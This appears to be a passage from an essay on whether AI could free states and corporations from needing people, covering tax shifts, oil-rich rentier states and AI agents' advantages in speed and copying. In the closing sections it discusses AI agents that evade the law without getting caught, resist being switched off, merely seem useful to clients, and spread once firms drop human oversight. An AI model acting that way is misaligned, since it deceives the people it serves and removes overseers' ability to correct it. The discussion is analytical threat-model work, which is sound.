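| Wages | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Profits | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Tax on profits | 8 | 12 | 17 |
| Other taxes | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Total tax | 39 | 34 | 39 |
| Share of tax from wages | 46% | 26% | 23% |

When 25 units of income move from wages, taxed at 36%, to profits, taxed at 16%, the government loses 5 units, or about 13% of its revenue. The loss is the difference between the two tax rates multiplied by the amount of income that moves, which here is (0.36 − 0.16) × 25 = 5. To recover the money, the government has to raise the tax on profits from 16% to about 23%.

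That increase is fairly modest, and the government might not need it if AI made the economy grow, so the budget problem looks solvable. But solving it makes the political problem worse, because in the last column the government's total revenue is back to its original level, with less than a quarter coming from wages and 44% from company owners, up from 21%.

More realistic models give smaller effects. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models an EU in which machines take over another 5% of tasks in private firms and 2.5% in public services. Wages rise and the economy grows by 12%, but labour's share of income falls. If governments expand public services as fast as people want, the deficit grows by nearly 1% of the economy's output. If they hold services at today's level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5%. The outlook is worse if foreigners own the new machines,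 because much of the profit leaves the country and the government may not be able to tax it.

Governments could also rely more on taxing what people buy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites work by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggesting that consumption taxes could play the main part in redistribution while labour's share is falling. These taxes might fund a basic income, but they wouldn't make the government need the people who receive it. If the government gives someone £1,000 and a fifth of it returns as tax when she spends it, the government would still save £800 by not paying her.

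### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work, usually oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that a government becomes less responsive when it doesn't need to tax people and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

The best-known study, Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), covers 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross found that countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for how rich they were and how democratic they had been five years earlier. He found some support for three explanations: oil governments kept people content with low taxes and generous spending, they spent more on armed forces, and fewer of their people moved into jobs where workers tend to organise.

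Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They thought comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark reveals little about oil, because the two differ in many other ways. So they compared each country with its own past, in some cases back to 1800. On the whole, countries did not become less democratic as they earned more from oil and minerals, and some of the results suggested they became more democratic.

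Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that treating the long history as a single period hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poor countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and received the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil made dictatorships less likely to become democracies after nationalisation, but not before.

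This reply seems fairly convincing because it fits the theory: oil should make a government less dependent on its citizens only if the government gets the money. But it concerns the survival of existing dictatorships. The evidence that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships is much weaker, and most of the countries that now lead in AI or spend heavily on it are democracies, with China the obvious exception.

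Norway is the standard counterexample. It struck oil in 1969 and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. *When capital buys intelligence* contrasts it with Equatorial Guinea, where little of the oil money reaches ordinary people. One common explanation is that Norway was a democracy with honest officials long before it found oil, whereas Teodoro Obiang had ruled Equatorial Guinea for sixteen years when companies found its largest field in 1995. Another is that Norway puts its oil income into a fund and limits spending to roughly the fund's expected return, now 3% a year.

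A third reason Norway is a weaker counterexample than it seems is that it never stopped taxing its people. OECD figures imply that personal income tax and social security contributions came to about 19% of the Norwegian economy in 2023, compared with an average of 17% across OECD members. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a lot of oil money while still taxing its people, which is not evidence that it could do without taxpayers.

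Life in a rentier state can also be comfortable. Qatar's citizens pay no income tax on their wages and are among the richest people in the world. In 2021 they elected two-thirds of a national council for the first time, but a referendum in 2024 ended those elections. This looks like relative displacement, in which people keep their income but lose their influence. The migrants who do most of Qatar's work have even less influence, although the country could hardly function without them.

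### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) apply the lesson of the rentier states to AI. They argue that governments and companies invest in people's schooling, health and wages because productive people make them richer, so if AI does the work, those investments will no longer pay and powerful people will stop making them. They want to avert AI catastrophes without concentrating power, spread AI in forms that keep individuals productive, and strengthen democratic institutions.

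*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay on a personal blog, accepts the diagnosis but argues that elected representatives can't be relied on to fix the problem. It proposes citizens' assemblies chosen by lottery. These might well make better decisions, since their members don't need campaign money. But they would need a government willing to carry out those decisions, so this remedy depends on the same institutions as voting does.

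A more basic objection is that governments don't invest in people only to make them productive. Agustina Paglayan (2022) found in *Education or Indoctrination?* that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after civil wars, to teach the children of rebellious peasants to obey. A government that didn't need workers might therefore still keep its schools open to teach obedience, though parents might not choose that kind of school.

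AI also differs from oil in who owns it. A government usually claims the oil under its territory, while AI profits belong to companies that can move some of their business elsewhere. On Tilly's account, whoever supplies a government's money can bargain with it, so a government that depends on taxes from AI companies would have to listen to their owners. The owners' bargaining power could add to the influence that business already has over policy.

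Ireland gives some idea of what happens when a state depends on a few companies for revenue. It gets 21.5% of its tax revenue from corporate profits, nearly twice the OECD average, and the European Commission notes its growing reliance on multinationals. In 2016 the Commission ordered Apple to pay Ireland €13 billion in unpaid taxes. The Irish government went to court to avoid receiving the money and lost in 2024. Delaware, which relies on company fees, is considering a law to attract AI-run companies. Yet Ireland holds free elections and its people live well, so this dependence can distort a government's decisions without ending democracy. Ireland still gets almost half its tax revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions.

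Oil money may even help some democracies. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that in very unequal countries, rich people fear democracy less if the government can pay for services with oil revenue instead of their taxes. This gives little reassurance about AI, because some of the richest people would own the AI companies, which voters would want to tax.

It is unclear how likely all this is. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a future in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but calls this a tail risk and thinks an abundant world with unprecedented freedom is also possible.

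### Rights that outlast the need for people

The strongest reason for optimism is that people often keep rights after the need that produced them is gone. In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age to 18, largely because men could be drafted for Vietnam at that age. The draft ended two years later, and 18-year-olds can still vote. Britain also didn't take away anyone's vote after it called up its last conscripts in 1960.

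Pensioners are a larger example. Most of them no longer work and are too old for military service, yet EU governments spent 10.7% of GDP on pensions in 2024. Pensioners and everyone else without a job paid labour taxes worth only about 2.4% of GDP. In 2024 the British government withdrew a winter fuel payment from about ten million pensioners, who couldn't strike but could still vote. The governing party did badly in local elections the following May, and in June the government restored the payment to most of them.

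Pensioners show that voters can defend a large income without doing any work. But workers have their own reasons to support pensions, since they have parents and expect to grow old. The owners of AI companies would have no such reason to support people who had permanently lost their jobs. Pensioners also live in states that still need most other adults, so their success doesn't show what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone.

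People can also lose a right in practice while the constitution still guarantees it. The American constitution has banned racial discrimination in voting since 1870. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896. The state then introduced new property and literacy tests, and by 1904 it had about 1,300. The federal government did not effectively restore the right until 1965.

Constitutions work when judges, officials and soldiers act on them, and when each expects the others to do the same. AI systems could replace many of these people. A government could build AI officials that refuse illegal orders more reliably than humans do, but only if it wanted to, and a leader planning to ignore a court would prefer officials that obeyed illegal orders.

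### The dependence under the others

The need for citizens has restrained states, most clearly where people could withhold taxes or refuse to fight. It was never the only restraint, and it did little to protect people the state could coerce.

AI could remove much of states' dependence on their citizens. The need for taxes on work would go first, because income would move from wages to profits even if no government used AI itself. The need for soldiers and officials should last longer. Drones have caused many of the casualties in Ukraine, but both sides have still needed hundreds of thousands of troops. Voting rights survived the end of conscription and might survive these changes too, but no democracy has yet tried to preserve them when it needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their service.

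The other protections that AI doesn't directly remove depend on this one, the state's need for its citizens. People can own AI companies only as long as a state enforces their property rights, and company law can require a human in charge only as long as a legislature keeps the rule. Even workers have relied on the state, as the strikers at Flint did.

A fall in the share of tax that comes from work would be an early warning that states need their citizens less. In the EU that share has barely moved, from 51.9% in 2014 to 51.5% in 2024 by the European Commission's measure. Across the OECD, taxes took 35.1% of the cost of employing an average single worker in 2025, the most since 2016, according to *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (The Irish Times, 2026). So governments still need workers' money. They would have stopped needing their citizens if they could take something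 valuable from most voters, as the British government did from pensioners, and neither lose office nor have to give it back.

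## How AI agents differ from corporations in copying, speed and unity

The explanations tested so far all depend on corporations or states needing something from people. Katja Grace's list includes a simpler explanation, that corporations may have remained manageable because they consist of people and are not much smarter or faster than the people around them. If so, a company that needed no workers or customers would still have been manageable, and AI agents could be dangerous even while companies still needed people.

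### What a corporation can't do better than its staff

Yudkowsky gives the fullest version of this explanation on Arbital. A corporation far outdoes any individual at work it can divide up, such as designing an airliner. But it can't think faster than its staff, because hiring more people doesn't speed up any one person's thoughts. AISafety.info gives the example that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute.

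Strategy is also hard to divide among people. Nobody knows how to combine the judgement of a thousand managers into a better plan than the best of them could make alone, and Yudkowsky thinks corporations often plan worse than their own chief executives. A few companies have run prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. These markets can pool what staff know about the near future, but there is no equivalent for choosing a strategy. Yudkowsky suspects most companies avoid prediction markets because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers.

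A corporation can do little to make itself cleverer. Its thinking happens mostly in human brains, which it can't redesign, and its attempts to reorganise often just add bureaucracy. An AI system might be able to improve its own algorithms, then use those improvements to find more.

The people in a corporation also have interests of their own. Executives who had a rival's boss murdered might help their company, but they would risk prison themselves. Yudkowsky thinks even tobacco executives would balk at turning the world into paperclips, since they live in it too. An AI agent doesn't breathe or have children, so it wouldn't have this reason to hold back.

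Finally, every corporation is surrounded by other companies, governments and trading partners, made up of people who think at about the same speed. Competing AI agents would also be surrounded by equals and might keep each other in check. But this would help people only if people could still keep up with the agents. Merchants who competed for enslaved Africans restrained one another's prices, but this did not help the captives.

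Yudkowsky warns against arguing from corporations in either direction, so not every difference he lists between them and AI counts here. Several, such as the ability to invent technology that makes every rival irrelevant, matter only for a single superintelligence. But speed, copying and unity could matter even if no agent were much cleverer than a good manager.

### Speed

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) points out that microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI system might do eleven days' thinking in a second. The speed of the components is weak evidence of how long a whole thought takes, but a much smaller advantage would still matter. If a company's agents made decisions fifty times as fast as people do, they would make 25 years' worth of decisions while a regulator spent six months investigating a complaint. Concrete would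 still take days to set, though, and customers would take as long as ever to decide, so the advantage would be greatest in finance, software and other business done on computers.

Corporations have sometimes been able to act before anyone could stop them. In 1770 a letter from Calcutta took about six months to reach London, so the East India Company's council could raise the land tax during a famine, and collect it, before anyone in London could object. The council had this advantage because news travelled slowly, not because its members thought faster than other people.

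Slow supervisors can sometimes compensate by writing rules in advance for machines to apply quickly. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made the fall worse, as Hadfield and Koh note. A safeguard at a Chicago exchange then automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. No human could have reacted that quickly. But such rules work only for problems that somebody has foreseen.

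### Why competition changes firms slowly

Competition mostly hasn't bred corporations that pursue profit more cleverly and ruthlessly with each generation. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains that bankruptcy removes bad companies, but the next companies will be better only if they resemble the survivors. Similarly, we see more long-lived stars because they burn for longer, but new stars don't inherit whatever made those last.

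The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, shows how much the resemblance matters:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is some characteristic of a firm, w is the factor by which the firm grows, and w̄ is the average of w across all firms. On the left, Δz̄ is the change in the average of z. The first term on the right measures selection, and is positive if firms with more of the characteristic grow faster. The second term measures how much the characteristic changes between each firm and its successors. Δz is that change, and E means the average over all firms. If firms copy themselves perfectly, the second term is zero.

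Suppose half the firms in an industry stop having people check what their AI agents do, and these firms grow by a factor of 1.2 while the rest stay the same size. Let z be 1 for a firm without human oversight and 0 for a firm with it. The covariance is 0.05 and average growth is 1.1, so the first term is 0.05/1.1, or about 4.5 percentage points. If every firm passes on its practice exactly, firms without oversight go from 50% of the industry to 54.5%.

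Now suppose practices barely last, because managers leave and new offices develop their own habits. Soon 55% of the business descended from the firms without oversight lacks it, as does 45% of the business descended from the others, so only a tenth of the original difference has survived. The second term is now about −4.1 points, which leaves a gain of about 0.45 points. After ten rounds of exact copying, firms without oversight would make up 86% of the industry. With poor copying, their share would level off at about 50.5%, because each round would undo most of the gain from selection so far.

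Corporations are much closer to the second case. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters, so a useful gene can last long enough for others to build on it. But much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, who can't be copied. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that corporations vary and compete but can't replicate, because a spun-off division may have none of what made its parent successful. If companies could clone themselves, the descendants of one very successful firm might run every industry by now. Old listed companies disappear about as often as young ones, which also suggests that survivors don't build up much of an advantage.

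This argument is strongest for complicated features that need many rounds of selection. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that a single step can be enough, since a self-copying machine that loses its off switch needs no further improvement to spread. Another commenter noted that companies imitate each other's successful ideas without reproducing.

Dropping human oversight could spread in the same way, because any competitor can copy such a simple decision. After Clarence Saunders opened a self-service grocery in Memphis in 1916, unrelated rivals copied the idea, and within a few decades most Americans were fetching their own groceries. Imitation can also be slow. A third commenter complained that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, even after half a century of promotion. Weak selection helps explain why corporations aren't superb at pursuing profit,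 but it wouldn't reliably stop them from copying an obvious way to save money.

### Companies that could copy their staff

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines companies without these limits. Today a company has to find talented people and train them. If its best engineer were an AI agent, the company could run a million copies, as long as it could pay for the computing power. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together.

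Management might change even more. Patel imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, review every piece of code, handle every negotiation and report what they learn to a central "mega-Sundar". Since one good decision at that level can be worth billions, he thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for this one role. To enter another industry, the company could send copies of staff who had succeeded in its existing business. The new business would then inherit the company's culture almost intact, which does not happen with human companies.

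Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms would work. He also assumes that the copies would all pursue the company's interests. That may be too optimistic, since copies with different tasks and information could work against each other, as departments do now.

Companies like this could grow much larger. Economists have long asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything, and many of their answers involve the cost of coordinating people. Managers can't pass on everything they know, and staff would often rather not work, so somebody has to supervise them. Hadfield and Koh observe that these obstacles come from human nature and might not apply to AI agents. They describe a model in which, as the cost of running very different businesses together falls, the economy suddenly shifts from many specialised firms to a few giants. But they add that a large firm doesn't necessarily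 have market power or harm consumers.

Patel doubts that one firm would take over everything. He borrows an argument from Branwen, who thinks planning inside a company can be faster and cleverer than a market but can also drift away from reality. Profits and losses eventually correct that drift, but a firm with no competitors would lose much of this correction.

Even a few giant firms would make the corporate record a poorer guide, because that record comes from an economy of many firms, which rivals and governments could usually outlast. Shareholders would also be worse off if, as Patel expects, AI managers knew everything that happened in the company while shareholders knew about as little as they do now.

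### Natural selection among AI agents

Hendrycks thinks that once AI agents spread by copying, natural selection will shape them regardless of what their designers want. Selection requires only that agents vary, that later agents resemble earlier ones, and that some spread more than others. He expects AI agents to meet all three conditions. Selection could also act quickly, because a new version might take minutes to produce rather than decades.

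He illustrates this with companies that give their agents different rules. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and occasionally something profitable that the first can't, so it tends to do better and other companies copy it. Managers check the agents carefully at first, then stop after months without a mistake. Agents that are hard to switch off also last longer.

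Human oversight can make results worse. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone outperformed people and AI working together. They also describe a model of a chain of decision-makers, each of whom may correct earlier errors or introduce new ones. The final decision should go to whoever corrects the most errors for each new one they introduce. That is probably still a person today, but if it became an AI system, a firm that insisted on human approval would make more mistakes.

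Hendrycks's conclusion that selection will favour "selfish" agents is less secure. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. But an agent can spread by being good to the people who choose it. If an agent gives honest tax advice because it cares about its clients, they may recommend it to others, and selection will then favour agents that care. Hendrycks replies that an agent can spread just as well by only seeming useful, which is a serious problem when clients can't check its work. Selection also doesn't favour caring about people who aren't clients.

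He argues that selfish people cooperate because they need one another, and that AI agents would have reason to cooperate with people only as long as people had something to offer. Fast copying would speed up the shift away from cooperation, but the agents' reason for it would be that they no longer needed people.

### Who decides what gets copied

Boudry and Friederich doubt in *The Selfish Machine* that selection will favour selfish AI systems, because people still choose which systems to copy. But they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. So they and Hendrycks disagree largely about whether people will keep control of the copying.

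Developers mostly control which leading models spread at present, because they decide which ones to release. But developers also compete with each other, and Andon Labs' Lukas Petersson thinks they are already training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly. Cattle breeders can choose docile bulls partly because choosing aggressive ones wouldn't increase milk production, whereas more ruthless models may give AI developers an advantage. Customers can also often adjust a model for their own purposes, and anyone can download an open-weight model and change it.

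Another reply to Hendrycks is that thousands of companies may use agents built on the same model. The Price equation supports this reply, because selection requires differences. Yudkowsky's essay discusses a proposal to encrypt the instructions of self-copying nanomachines, so that any error would scramble them completely. Every working copy would then be exact, leaving almost no variation and so almost no evolution. Similarly, if companies could change only the instructions they gave a shared model, selection could act only on those instructions and on the choice between a few models. A developer that discovered a dangerous behavior in the shared model could correct it everywhere at once.

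But agents that share a model can share its mistakes. Hadfield and Koh warn that errors by copied agents may not cancel out as human errors often do. They also suggest that a developer could sell competing firms agents that happen to keep prices high, even if the firms never agree to it.

Differences between employees make it more likely that someone will report wrongdoing, and a company run by copies of one AI agent could lose that protection. Suppose a hundred employees know about a fraud, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. If a hundred copies of one agent all respond in the same way, the chance is still 2%. Real copies would have different instructions and information, so they wouldn't match perfectly. A developer could also make the agent 95% likely to report fraud, and the copies would then be more reliable than the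 employees. One developer's choices could therefore make a company of copies much worse or much better than a company of people.

The most hopeful reply is that AI agents may be guided by better values than profit maximisation. A rule to maximise profit doesn't forbid a company from lying to smokers, so any restraint has to come from the law or from people inside the company. Today's agents learn from vast amounts of human writing, and developers then train them further using people's ratings or a written set of principles. Agents may have learned some decency from this training, as Claudius seemed to have done when it refused to order harmful substances.

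This could be an advantage over corporations, but it is hard to verify. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers can't be sure what goals their training has produced. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also began giving terrible advice on other subjects, such as suggesting that someone with marriage problems hire an assassin. If a small amount of bad training can do that, a company might accidentally remove an agent's good values.

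### How much of the record this explains

Corporations consist of people and are not much cleverer or faster than other people, which is why none of them got completely out of hand. The East India Company blundered into near-bankruptcy, which gave Parliament a chance to intervene. In the Congo, a shipping clerk could work out what was happening from the cargo. Once outsiders understood what these companies were doing, they could organise faster than the companies could adapt.

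It explains much less about how people fared in the meantime. The companies in Bengal and the Congo were also made up of people and were no cleverer than the companies in Britain, yet they treated the local population far worse. Features that all these companies shared can't explain that difference. Whether people could refuse to work, sue or vote explains it better. Cigarette companies, also made up of ordinary people, deceived the public for half a century.

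The explanation also overlaps with the need for labour. Corporations consist of people because they needed people to do the work. A company that replaced its staff with AI agents would therefore lose both the employees who could strike and the human slowness, disagreement and self-interest that restrained it.

AI agents could remove the limits on copying, speed and unity that corporations face, but so far they have removed only some of them. They are easy to copy and can act quickly, but the ones that ran shops and cafés did it worse than a competent person would. One sign that the limits were failing would be if firms that dropped human oversight outgrew the firms that kept it, and competitors dropped it too within months. Another would be if one company entered many unrelated industries with copies of the same managers and succeeded in most of them, which human companies have rarely done.
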